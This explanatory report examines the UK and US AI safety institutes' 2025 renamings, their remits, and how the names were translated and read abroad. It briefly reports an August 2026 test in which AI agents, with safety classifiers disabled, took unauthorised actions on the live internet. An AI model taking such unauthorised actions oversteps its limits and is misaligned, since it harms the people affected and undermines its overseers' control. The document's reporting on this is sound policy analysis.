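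The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported Kyle's assurance alongside the exclusion of bias and Rishi Sunak's promise, as prime minister in 2023, that the institute would explore social harms. Meyer added that the institute had invited grant applications on such subjects, including AI that reinforces social biases when transport or emergency services use it. Given Sunak's promise and the invitation for grant applications, "always" is wrong as a description of the institute's remit.

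ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) carries a statement from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI. Its head of digital policy for the UK and EU, Ayesha Bhatti, accepted that the institute would no longer commit to work on bias, but thought that the rebranding "achieves little" because the focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks". If she is right, Kyle removed a duty that the institute had scarcely begun to carry out, and both of his claims could be true, because the daily work stayed much the same while the remit narrowed. The change still mattered, because a public body has to explain why it is neglecting a subject in its remit, and after February 2025 the institute no longer had to do this for bias.

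Kyle could shorten the list by announcement because Parliament had never set it in law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that ministers created the institute by decision. It argues that the rebranding removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and left affected people with fewer ways to challenge it.

### Narrower, unchanged or broader

English-speaking observers interpreted all of this in three incompatible ways, mostly because they had different ideas of what the old institute was for.

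People who judged the renaming against the promises of 2023 saw it as a narrowing of focus. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports at length a statement by Birtwistle, who said that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'" and towards "a far narrower set of concerns". He thought this was out of step with what the public wanted. Kyle had claimed that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but neither of them cited a survey.

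In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa (2025), a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, found that the institute had changed its public materials as well as its name. It had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". This is useful evidence that the exclusion reached the institute's own documents. The paper's conclusion that the institute now deals "only" with security risks is weaker. Rachovitsa defines AI security as the protection of AI models, systems and infrastructure from outside threats, which would exclude even research on whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons, whereas Kyle meant the protection of the country.

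People who looked at the tests the institute had run could naturally see the renaming as continuity. Ritchie and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that had organised a conference with the institute in 2024, judged that its "fundamental objectives remained unchanged" and that the new name perhaps reflected "a desire to align messaging with US allies". They cite the government's own announcement, so they do not independently confirm Kyle's claim. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also thought that the new name better described the work the institute was already doing. He argued that "AI safety" had always suggested human extinction to the public, whereas the institute had in practice tested for weapons, hacking and disinformation. He welcomed the change for that reason, but thought it would be unfortunate if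 bias lost attention too.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, was less interested in which word the British chose. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, quotes its president, Brad Carson, who said that "the work needs to go on" whatever the institute is called. In his view, security and safety "go hand in hand" because a country cannot be secure while its AI is unsafe, and it is less safe if it neglects national security. The group published this before Kyle's speech, so Carson was commenting on the name and the mood after Paris. His argument works well for a model that helps terrorists or escapes its operators' control, but it is harder to apply to a lending model that treats some applicants unfairly, which was the kind of subject Kyle was about to exclude.

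The most surprising reading of the change is that it broadened the institute's work, but this reading has some support. On the morning of the announcement, the trade news service MLex described a "broadened role" that went beyond existential risks to fraud and child abuse, in *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Similarly, an OECD analyst wrote in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, that the new name reflected "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks". According to the entry, cyber threats and adversarial uses were added to the original testing of frontier models.

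The database entry is unreliable as a history. It dates the renaming to January 2025, presents cyber threats as new although they were in the remit from the start, and does not mention the exclusion of bias. An analyst added it seventeen months after the renaming, so it is not evidence of how governments reacted at the time. Still, officials in other countries may well look the institute up there, and they would conclude that Britain had added security to safety rather than replaced safety with security. Anyone who counts only the new team and the new partnerships could reach the same conclusion.

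Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, a research institute in New York, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. Khlaaf argued that such models have security weaknesses of their own and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. The institute might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security, Khlaaf warned, and so clear these systems for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry, and on the same day the government had announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services. Kyle had described the defence work as an assessment of what models can do, not as a step towards buying them, so the objection concerns a use of the institute that he had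 not announced. The objection also applies whatever the institute's remit, since an institute with a broad remit could still test models badly.

### What would survive translation

An official in Berlin or Beijing might not have understood the press release's headline in a literal translation that used one word for both safety and security. Hogarth's remark about the institute's focus, which British critics disputed, would have seemed obviously true. The OECD's phrase "both safety and security" would have needed an explanatory note. These parts of the change were only about wording, as was most of the argument over whether the new word described the institute's earlier work better.

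The sentence about bias would have been clear in any language, as would the criminal misuse team, the Home Office's role, the tests of foreign models and the promise to allies. "National security" would also have been clear, because Chinese and German both mark it with a qualifier, and so would Birtwistle's complaint that the government was pivoting towards national security. The exclusion of bias bore most directly on a shared agenda. Kyle could have excluded bias without renaming the institute, or renamed it and kept bias in its remit, as he kept loss of control.

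## How the British name was translated and read abroad

There is little evidence of how the new British name appeared in other languages, and most of it is late. Three Chinese news reports, a Chinese academic paper and a Greek news article print the name in some form, and all five date from 2026. Three searches for Chinese coverage of the February 2025 announcement returned only English pages, and three searches of Korean news returned nothing in Korean. The examples therefore show what a Chinese reader can learn from the name now, but not how anyone in Beijing reacted when Peter Kyle announced it in Munich. None of them is a foreign government's comment on the change.

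### What Chinese and Greek readers saw

On 4 August 2026 the institute published a report about AI agents that had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Zhang (张, 2026) covered it from London for the state news agency Xinhua in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*. Lü (吕, 2026) covered it for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, and Kaiserlidis (Καϊσερλίδης, 2026) for the Greek news site iefimerida in *Έκθεση-σοκ για την AI*. In October the Chinese technology site IThome (IT之家, 2026) described the institute in *英国将加强网络防御，AI国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度*, an article about a planned speech by the British AI minister. In the academic paper, Zhao proposes a new Chinese word for "security".

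| Source and date | Name as printed | Transliteration and literal sense | English name given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, 15 May 2026 | AI Safety Institute, then AI Security Institute | None: English words in a Chinese text | Both names |
| Zhang, 5 August 2026 | 英国人工智能安全研究所 | *Yingguo rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo*, "British artificial intelligence *anquan* research institute" | None |
| Lü, 5 August 2026 | 英国人工智能安全研究所（AISI） | The same | Initials only |
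| Kaiserlidis, 5 August 2026 | AI Safety and Security Institute (AISI) | None: English words in a Greek text | A name the institute has never had |
| IThome, 12 October 2026 | 人工智能安全研究院（AI Security Institute，AISI） | *Rengong zhineng anquan yanjiuyuan*, "artificial intelligence *anquan* research institute" | The current name |

None of the three Chinese news reports mentions that the institute once had another name, unsurprisingly, since the change was eighteen months old by August 2026 and had no bearing on the test. Readers of Zhang or Lü cannot tell which English name the reporter was translating, because 人工智能安全研究所 is a correct translation of both. A newsroom that had adopted it in 2023 would have had no reason to revise it in 2025. Lü's article also gives the institute's initials, but these stayed the same after the renaming. The reports do differ in their word for "institute", which did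 not change in English. Zhang and Lü write *yanjiusuo*, while IThome writes *yanjiuyuan*.

Lü's headline, translated word for word, says that a British AI *anquan* body has disclosed that models went out of control in an *anquan* test. The article refers to a *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) evaluation and says the testers had switched off the *anquan* classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. Someone translating the article into English would probably write "security" for the institute, "cybersecurity" for the evaluation and "safety" for the filters. The qualifier *wangluo* identifies the evaluation as cybersecurity, but the translator would need some knowledge of the field to choose between "safety" and "security" for the other two.

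IThome gives its readers the most information about the name. Those who read English can see "Security" in the bracketed name, though only those who remember the earlier name would know that the word was new. The article uses *wangluo anquan* for the cybersecurity industry and *guojia anquan* for a British national security investment fund, but only *anquan* for the institute. A Chinese reader would naturally take the institute's subject to be broader than cybersecurity or national security. IThome's description supports this reading, as it describes the institute as building up evidence on the risks of AI to inform government decisions and does not mention crime or national security.

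The institute's name in the Greek article looks like a slip. Greek has one ordinary word for both safety and security, *asfaleia*, and Kaiserlidis uses it in writing that the institute's report raises new questions about the *asfaleia* of the most advanced AI systems. But the article gives the institute's name in English, with both "Safety" and "Security" in it. Kaiserlidis may have combined the old and new names, or copied someone else who did. The effect on a Greek reader would be much like that of the OECD's database entry, which describes the renaming as adding security to safety. "Safety and Security" was a reasonable description for a report on AI agents that misbehaved of their own accord during a hacking exercise, but one article cannot show how the Greek press in general handled the name.

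Yicai's (第一财经) short news item *英国将斥资6亿英镑布局AI安全，防范新兴生物威胁* (October 2026) shows how much *anquan* can cover when no institute is involved. It reported that Britain would spend about £600 million on "AI *anquan*", mainly against biological, health and cybersecurity threats from AI. The sum included £100 million for a laboratory for AI and *shengwu anquan*, which can mean either biosafety (preventing accidents with dangerous organisms) or biosecurity (keeping them away from people who would use them as weapons). Most of this spending would fall under "security" in the sense the British government has preferred since 2025, but the Chinese term for it is still AI *anquan*, as it would have been in 2023.

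### Choices for a translator

The easiest choice is to use the same word for "safety" and "security", as all three Chinese news reports did. This is harmless in an article about something else, but it can reverse the meaning of an article about the renaming. Meyer's headline in Fortune began "U.K. drops AI safety focus", which would literally become "Britain drops AI *anquan* focus" in Chinese. A Chinese reader could take this to mean that Britain had stopped worrying about AI *anquan* of every kind, including weapons and cyberattacks, which is nearly the opposite of what Kyle announced. The institute's old and new names would also be identical, since both would be "AI *Anquan* Institute". A German translator would have the same trouble with *Sicherheit*, and a Spanish one with *seguridad*.

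Leaving the name in English keeps the contrast between "safety" and "security" if readers know both words. Zhao, writing a paper for computer scientists, can assume they do. A general news agency has less freedom to leave names in English. Zhang's dispatch writes even the name of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in Chinese, as 克劳德-神话5, so "AI Security Institute" in Latin letters would have looked out of place.

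A gloss in brackets, like IThome's, is a compromise. But to convey the change, it would need a sentence or two giving both English names and explaining how they differ, for example that the institute had replaced "safety", which covers accidents and faults, with "security", which suggests attackers. A reporter might well include that in a story about the renaming but not in one about a test.

The riskiest choice is a narrower word, because it fixes a meaning that the English name leaves open. A Chinese translator could write *guojia anquan*, "national security", which would make the change visible but omit a good deal of what Kyle announced. His written statement to Parliament set out two aims side by side, safeguarding national security and protecting citizens from crime, and ordinary fraud against a pensioner falls under the second. *Guojia anquan* is also part of the Chinese name of the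 Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service, so the institute might sound like a spy agency. *Xinxi anquan*, "information security", would also be too narrow, because it suggests a body that protects computers and data.

Korean has no general word for "security", so a translator has to interpret the new name. *Anbo* would make the institute a national security body, and *boan* would suggest the protection of information or premises. Keeping *anjeon*, the word for safety, would hide the change. A French translator who followed Institut Montaigne, which had called the old institute an *Institut de Sûreté*, could show the change by writing *Institut de sécurité*. But in French aviation *sûreté* means security and *sécurité* means safety, so a reader from that industry would think that Britain had moved from security to safety.

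These Korean, French, German and Spanish versions are examples of what a translator could write, not taken from newspapers in those languages. Journalists writing in those languages, like those in Japan, Portugal and Brazil, may have handled the name differently.

### The Center for AI Policy on English and Chinese

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington, connected the renaming with the Chinese language in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), an essay published on the day of Kyle's speech. The essay calls English "one of the few languages that differentiates between safety and security". It explains that safety concerns general harms, as in aviation or nuclear power, whereas security usually involves an adversary, and that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, including in discussions of AI.

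The essay's claim about languages goes too far. Korean, Japanese and French have separate words for safety and security, and speakers of languages with only one word can add a qualifier when they need the distinction. English usage is also less consistent than the essay suggests, since the British government treated the misuse of AI as a safety issue in 2023 and a security issue in 2025. It would be safer to say that English has two common words where many languages have one, and that English speakers do not agree on how to use them.

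The Center for AI Policy is mainly concerned about a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", which it traces to two policy trends. The first is that governments increasingly treat technology as a form of national power, and American policymakers in particular worry about China catching up or misusing American systems. The second is that some people now associate "AI safety" with harms such as emotional distress, which the essay describes as a highly partisan issue. The Center draws little from the comparison with Chinese. It does not ask whether Chinese officials would notice the renaming, or whether a government with one word for both safety and security would be less likely to drop part of the subject.

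The Center for AI Policy said the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator: biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It accepted that the merit of work on bias was debatable, but was more troubled that the institute would neglect systems that fail without anyone meaning harm. Its essay compared the new focus to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It warned that as governments and companies hand more decisions to AI, a malfunction in a water system, electricity grid or financial market could be devastating.

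Kyle's speech does not support the claim that only harms with a perpetrator remained, because it kept loss of control among the institute's concerns. The essay is more convincing about ordinary malfunctions, such as a model misreading a pressure gauge, because Kyle did not make the institute responsible for them in any of his texts. But the four areas that the government listed in 2023 did not cover them either. If the institute was neglecting these failures, the neglect probably began before the renaming.

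The Center for AI Policy accepted the word "security" but objected to a narrower agenda. American policymakers might be tempted to copy the British name, it wrote, and "That's fine", as long as the US institute went on studying both misuse and technical faults. It even suggested a name, the American AI Security Institute. The essay's aeroplane comparison would be easy to translate into Chinese because, unlike its title, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, it does not depend on a contrast between "safety" and "security".

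### Zhao's case for a second Chinese word

The Center for AI Policy feared that an institute concerned only with misuse would overlook faults. Zhao, at Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering, has nearly the opposite fear, that people who check carefully for faults will think they have dealt with *anquan* and overlook attackers. Zhao's paper, which gives a personal view rather than the university's, is the fullest Chinese discussion in this record that mentions the renaming.

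Zhao's paper opens with the renaming. Zhao describes the institute's launch in 2023 and the announcement of February 2025, and notes that the initials stayed the same while the key noun changed from "safety" to "security". Zhao takes this as evidence that the two words have different functions in classifying risks, setting the limits of governance and defining an organisation's mission. The paper does not discuss whether the British government was right to change the name, or mention that the institute gave up its work on bias.

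In the Chinese version, Zhao translates the name of the 2023 summit with *anquan* and puts "AI Safety Summit" in brackets after it, but gives the institute's two names only in English. Zhao's example would be hard to state in ordinary Chinese because the two names would be the same.

Zhao thinks Chinese engineers know the difference between safety and security but have no short, stable way to write it down, so each author has to explain it again. These explanations can clear up a conversation, but they do not get into keywords, course titles or database columns. Zhao draws on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied classification systems and argued that once an organisation builds a classification into its routines, the classification affects what people there notice and record. For instance, if a review form has a single box for *anquan*, nobody has a reason to ask why the box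 contains no analysis of attackers.

Chinese has set phrases for information security and cybersecurity, but Zhao argues that these cannot serve as a general word for security. They do not obviously cover physical protection, compromised suppliers, or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Writers who need a general term still use *anquan*, which also means safety.

Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*) for security. Giving safety a new word would be harder, because national standards have already fixed terms such as *gongneng anquan* (functional safety). Of the other words Zhao considers for security, *anfang* (安防) makes people think of burglar alarms and video surveillance, and *baomixing* (保密性) covers only confidentiality. *Anbao* already refers to protection against threats in public affairs. For example, China's embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police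 and an association of Chinese companies there use it in the name of a joint body that arranges protection for people and projects. *Anbao* also combines easily with other words, as in *wangluo anbao* for cybersecurity.

In Zhao's glossary, "AI safety" remains 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) and "AI security" becomes 人工智能安保 (*rengong zhineng anbao*). A Chinese newspaper using these terms could report the British change in one sentence, as a move from *anquan* to *anbao*.

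Zhao proposes a "dual-track" rule that leaves the names of existing laws and standards unchanged. Authors should cite official titles as written, so the Cybersecurity Law keeps *wangluo anquan* in its name. In their own analysis they should use the new term and explain it at first use, for example by writing *xinxi anquan* and adding that the paper calls this field *xinxi anbao*. They should also include the English word in brackets when they first mention safety or security, and avoid plain *anquan* for security in titles, abstracts and keywords. Writing for the general public need not change.

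The rule extends to the official names of institutions, but Zhao's paper does not make clear how it would apply to the British institute, whose official name is English. A strict reading would leave that name in English, as Zhao does, never giving a Chinese version. Someone else might reason that *anquan* is only a newspaper's translation, with no official standing, and replace it with *anbao*.

Zhao answers three objections, and considers the strongest to be that the usage is too well established to change, since *anquan* is in laws, textbooks, academic disciplines and professional qualifications. Zhao replies that new papers and courses can start using *anbao* without waiting for the rest, and that the spread of an ambiguous term through working documents makes a remedy more urgent. Zhao expects *anbao* to catch on if it saves people trouble and to disappear otherwise. This claim is modest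 and hard to fault, but the dual-track rule has a drawback that Zhao doesn't discuss. For some years the same field would have two names, and students would have to learn that *wangluo anquan* in the law and *wangluo anbao* in the lecture meant the same thing.

Another objection is that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term. Zhao concedes this but points out that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing. The word's association with guards and public order may even help by reminding engineers that security means protecting organisations and people as well as writing cryptographic algorithms.

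The last objection is that safety and security are too closely connected to be worth separating. Zhao compares them to causes, symptoms and treatments in medicine, which doctors distinguish although they are connected. Engineers have a slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe", which Zhao takes to mean that a security problem can defeat an argument that a system is safe. The slogan makes sense only if the two are different, and in Chinese, which has one word for both, it would be close to a tautology.

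The British renaming suits Zhao's purpose less well than it first appears. Zhao's glossary defines AI security as the ability of models, data, systems and the chain of deployment to resist threats, misuse and attack, so it is about protecting the AI system. The institute was mainly concerned with protecting the victims of people who use AI to do harm, even though the system itself may be working perfectly. In the letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name reflected risks such as people using the technology to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit fraud.

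Zhao's definition includes "misuse", which could cover such cases. But Zhao also describes safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, which covers a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon. On this view, the institute dropped "safety" from its name but continued to work on it. If Kyle was right that the work would not change, the same research went on under both names, so the renaming is better evidence that the two words overlap in British government usage than that there is a clear boundary between them.

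*Anbao* may still suit the British institute better than it suits Zhao's definition. The word is associated with guards and protecting people, which is closer to Kyle's concern with terrorists and criminals than to protecting model weights. A Chinese reader who saw 人工智能安保 without a definition might guess the British meaning more easily than Zhao's.

Newspapers have not taken up the proposal so far, judging by these few examples. The reports by Zhang, Lü, IThome and Yicai, published three to five months after Zhao's paper, all use *anquan*. It is too soon to call the proposal a failure, and Zhao had exempted the press from it.

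Zhao writes as a computer scientist with an interest in terminology, so the paper does not show how Chinese specialists in foreign policy or AI governance viewed the British decision. The news reports do not quote any such specialists either. University scholars or organisations such as Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, may have commented, but the evidence used here does not include any such comments.

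### A South Korean case for a second institute

The Asian reading that deals most directly with policy is an English-language paper, *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim, both then fellows at CSIS, wrote it after South Korea's presidential election of June 2025 and before the country's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. The advice in it is theirs, not the South Korean government's.

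In their one sentence on the British renaming, Bae and Kim write that the institute turned from safety in general to threats against the whole country, such as biological weapons, crime and cyberattacks that use AI. This makes the change sound larger than it was, because cybercrime and biological weapons had been on the institute's list since 2023. They do not mention bias or loss of control. Anyone who knew of the British decision only from their paper would conclude that the institute had narrowed its work to national security, and that this was sensible.

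Bae and Kim placed the renaming in a survey of how Britain and the United States were strengthening AI security, next to the British Strategic Defence Review and American export controls. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, published by the American AI Now Institute, also connected the new name with defence. It pointed to a run of announcements that large AI companies were bringing their models into national security work, which AI Now regarded as a danger. Bae and Kim expected British and American systems to set technical and policy standards for their allies, and worried that South Korea would not be able to meet them.

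They complain that their own country's policy favours promoting industry and safety at the expense of national security. Article 4 of the AI Basic Act excludes national defence and security on the assumption that other agencies will deal with them, but the authors found no clear legal basis elsewhere for using AI in those fields. The act also never uses the term "cybersecurity", so protection against hacking has to be inferred from the general requirement that AI systems be safe and trustworthy.

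South Korea's legislators had the vocabulary to treat cybersecurity separately from safety but, if Bae and Kim have read the act correctly, they treated it as part of safety anyway. Zhao hopes that a separate word would help Chinese institutions notice what they are leaving out. The Korean case suggests that such a word may be necessary but is not enough.

Bae and Kim did not recommend that South Korea rename its AI safety institute. The institute had only 14 staff, who already handled evaluation, policy research, technical development, standards and international cooperation, and it focused mainly on ethical and safety risks in the private sector. They proposed that the government consider designating a separate institution for threats to national security. South Korea had already taken a step in this direction in March 2025, when it launched a National AI Security Consultative Group, directed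 by the presidential National Security Office and coordinated by the National Intelligence Service. Bae and Kim did not suggest that the group was a response to the British renaming a month earlier.

The proposed institution would also do more than the British one. Besides identifying threats, it would have the authority to develop security technologies and would help bring advanced AI into military and government systems. Kyle had asked the British institute to assess what models could do, with the defence laboratory as a partner. Bae and Kim use "AI security" to include using AI for defence as well as defending against it. This differs from both Zhao's meaning, protecting AI systems, and Kyle's, protecting the public from people who misuse them.

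If the South Korean government followed this advice, the British institute would have two counterparts in Seoul, one for safety and one for security, and British officials would have to decide which to contact about a model that could help make a biological weapon. Bae and Kim do not discuss this difficulty. They recommend that South Korea take part in "U.S.- and UK-led AI safety assessment frameworks", so they kept the word "safety" for the allies' joint work even though Britain had just dropped it from its institute's name.

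## June 2025: the US institute drops "safety"

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name contained neither "safety" nor "security", so translators did not have to choose between words for the two.

At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Lutnick said that people wanted a place to go with questions such as "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned name still included "safety", citing two unnamed sources. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.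 Officials are unlikely to have redesigned the institute in the five days before Lutnick's announcement, so the missing word alone is weak evidence that they had dropped any of the work.

### What Lutnick announced

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he promised AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

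The centre would stay within NIST and become industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems and for joint research on them. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and help companies write voluntary standards, but Lutnick gave it no power to compel anyone.

Lutnick said the institute's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three had been among the TRAINS taskforce's subjects in 2024. The word "demonstrable" was more of a departure, and Lutnick did not define it. Officials could have excluded loss of control as speculative, or included it because "such as" left the list open. Lutnick also did not mention bias or privacy, but unlike Peter Kyle in Munich, he did not rule any subject out.

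Several of the centre's tasks concerned other countries' AI. It would examine adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden ways into a system). It would also assess how widely people were adopting foreign systems and the state of international AI competition. Lutnick did not say which countries were adversaries, or how the centre would treat models from countries that presumably were not, such as France or Canada.

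The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. "Security" appears seven times, once in the name of the Department of Homeland Security. It refers both to protecting AI systems and to protecting the country, and the British name can also be read either way. Kyle had announced a turn towards security in the British institute's new name. Lutnick's turn was at least as sharp, but only someone who read the list of tasks would have noticed it.

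### Standards and foreign regulation

The last task on the list affected partner governments most directly. The centre would represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It would also work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

This made working with the centre awkward for some other members of the network. The European Commission's AI Office was responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, many of them American, and South Korea had its AI Basic Act. Officials from both would be sharing test methods with a body instructed to resist rules it considered unnecessary. Lutnick did not name either law, and his statement did not forbid technical cooperation.

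Lutnick used the word "standards" in several senses. It meant requirements he disliked when he spoke of standards that had limited innovators, and requirements he meant to keep when he spoke of national security standards. Voluntary standards were technical documents that companies could choose to follow, and international standards were documents he wanted Americans to dominate. A foreign official who saw only the institute's new name might have expected a neutral technical office, which fits only one of these senses.

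In November 2026 Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI safety institute, said he wanted other countries to recognise the results of Korean tests, so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each market. The reporter Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) wrote in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* that the institute planned to align its criteria and methods with those of other major countries. A smaller partner like South Korea benefits from common standards whoever writes them, but has less say in them if one partner sets out to dominate.

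### How Kim Myuhng-joo read the change

Within two days of the American renaming, Kim told MLex that he did not expect it to have a major impact on the network, which was still young. He saw it as a sign that the Trump administration meant to keep or strengthen American dominance (Yoo, 2025, *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network*). This is the only comment from a partner government's official in the evidence used here, and five searches of the Korean press found no Korean version of it. It does not show what the European Commission, France, Canada or Singapore thought.

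Kim thought the administration wanted to keep leading international efforts on safety and trust while promoting innovation. He took the word "center" as a clue that the American body was meant to be at the centre of the network. This probably reads too much into the name, since "center" is a routine American title for an office or research unit. The wordplay also does not carry over into Korean. In *미 정부 AI 안전 수장, 오픈AI 이사회 합류…"정렬 없는 초지능은 인류 멸망"*, Yu Jin (유, 2026) calls the body the AI 표준혁신센터, whose last two syllables, *senteo*, are a loanword for an office or facility. Kim's broader conclusion does not depend on the wordplay, since Lutnick himself had used the word "dominance".

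American leadership of the network was less settled than Kim's remark suggests. Undated slides from his own institute, Korea AISI, apparently made in the spring of 2025, list the United States as the network's chair but describe the chairmanship as undecided from the Paris summit until July. They mention the change of administration in Washington and the new British name as developments affecting the network. Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that Kim said in July that Britain would take over from the United States after November. Cooperation continued, at least at first, as Kim had predicted. In September, NIST (2025) described joint work by the US centre and the British institute on security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

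That autumn Kim put both renamings on a timeline of the network, without comment, in his slides for *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship* (2025). On the next slide he distinguishes *anjeon* (safety), *boan* (the protection of systems and information) and *anbo* (national security). He takes his definition of safety from the AI Basic Act, as a state in which the public is protected from AI's risks and can trust AI. He seems to connect *boan* with the causes of a risk and *anbo* with how far its effects reach. The slide also lists defective AI, misuse and wider social risks.

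Under this scheme, security and national security are ways of looking at parts of safety. Lutnick's list would then cover some of the work of Kim's institute, mainly on misuse that affects the whole country, and the two bodies could cooperate on that part without agreeing about the rest. This may be why Kim was so calm about the change in June, though he did not give this reason.

### Japanese and Chinese interests

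A Japanese account from October 2025 also focused on American advantage. In *米国第二次トランプ政権におけるデジタル政策の現状*, Kaori Ito (伊藤, 2025) described a shift from policies that stressed safety and international coordination to deregulation and investment, intended to make the United States more competitive and establish its global superiority. Ito wrote for the New York office shared by Japan's trade promotion organisation and the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, which houses the Japanese AI safety institute. Ito was discussing Trump's digital policy as a whole, so the account shows how a Japanese official body understood the context of the renaming and is not a reaction to the name.

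China was outside the network but had its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, predicted that the association might find it hard to work with the United States. It cited uncertainty about the future of the renamed US centre, the administration's preference for talking about opportunity, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. No statement by the association supports or contradicts this American assessment.

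### Priorities or branding

American commentators disagreed about whether the change went beyond the name. Emma Whitford initially judged, in an assessment published on 4 June, that it did not dramatically alter the office's work. In *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, Whitford (2025) attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety", which they equated with burdensome regulation. A foreign government that accepted this explanation could treat the name as a matter of domestic politics and carry on as before.

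Americans for Responsible Innovation took much the same view. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson pointed to the centre's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. He was more concerned about whether Congress would give the centre enough money and authority.

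Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, was at first fairly positive too. In *From Safety to Secure Innovation*, an essay published the day after the announcement, he welcomed the emphasis on standards and on work with industry, though he found Lutnick's language on national security "somewhat contradictory". He distinguished security, which covers technical and operational matters, from safety, which can extend to how AI affects people and institutions. He ended by doubting whether security would be enough.

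A month later he was more critical. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued that the government had changed its approach to AI governance. The old institute had started from the premise that beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety on science, while the new centre put innovation, speed and competitiveness first. They connected this change with OpenAI's request to the White House in March for a reimagined institute that would serve as companies' single "front door" to the government. They thought a focus on security was easier to measure but possibly too narrow, because "safety" implied a wider commitment to reducing harm and considering long-term risks.

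In an analysis of 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, nearly 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development. Many respondents, then, wanted something other than what Lutnick offered. But the comments were about the plan, not the renaming, and people who respond to a government consultation are not a representative sample of the public.

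Carson was mostly judging the tests, while Carvão was mostly judging their purpose. Officials could use the same experiment, such as one on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, to ask for a delay or to promote an American product abroad as secure. A partner that only wanted to compare test methods had little reason to worry about the new name, but one that hoped for a common policy on risk had more.

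The centre has since changed its name again, which gives Carson's view some support. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "Super Intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's page for the renamed centre lists almost the same tasks as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI". A foreign reader who took the latest name literally would wrongly think that the centre had moved on to machines far beyond human ability. Carson's worry about resources also looks justified, since the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

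### Two bodies called CAISI

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, another member of the network, already used the US centre's new acronym, CAISI. The S stood for "Safety" in the Canadian name and "Standards" in the American one. The name that Axios had reported, the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, would have kept the word "safety" and avoided the clash.

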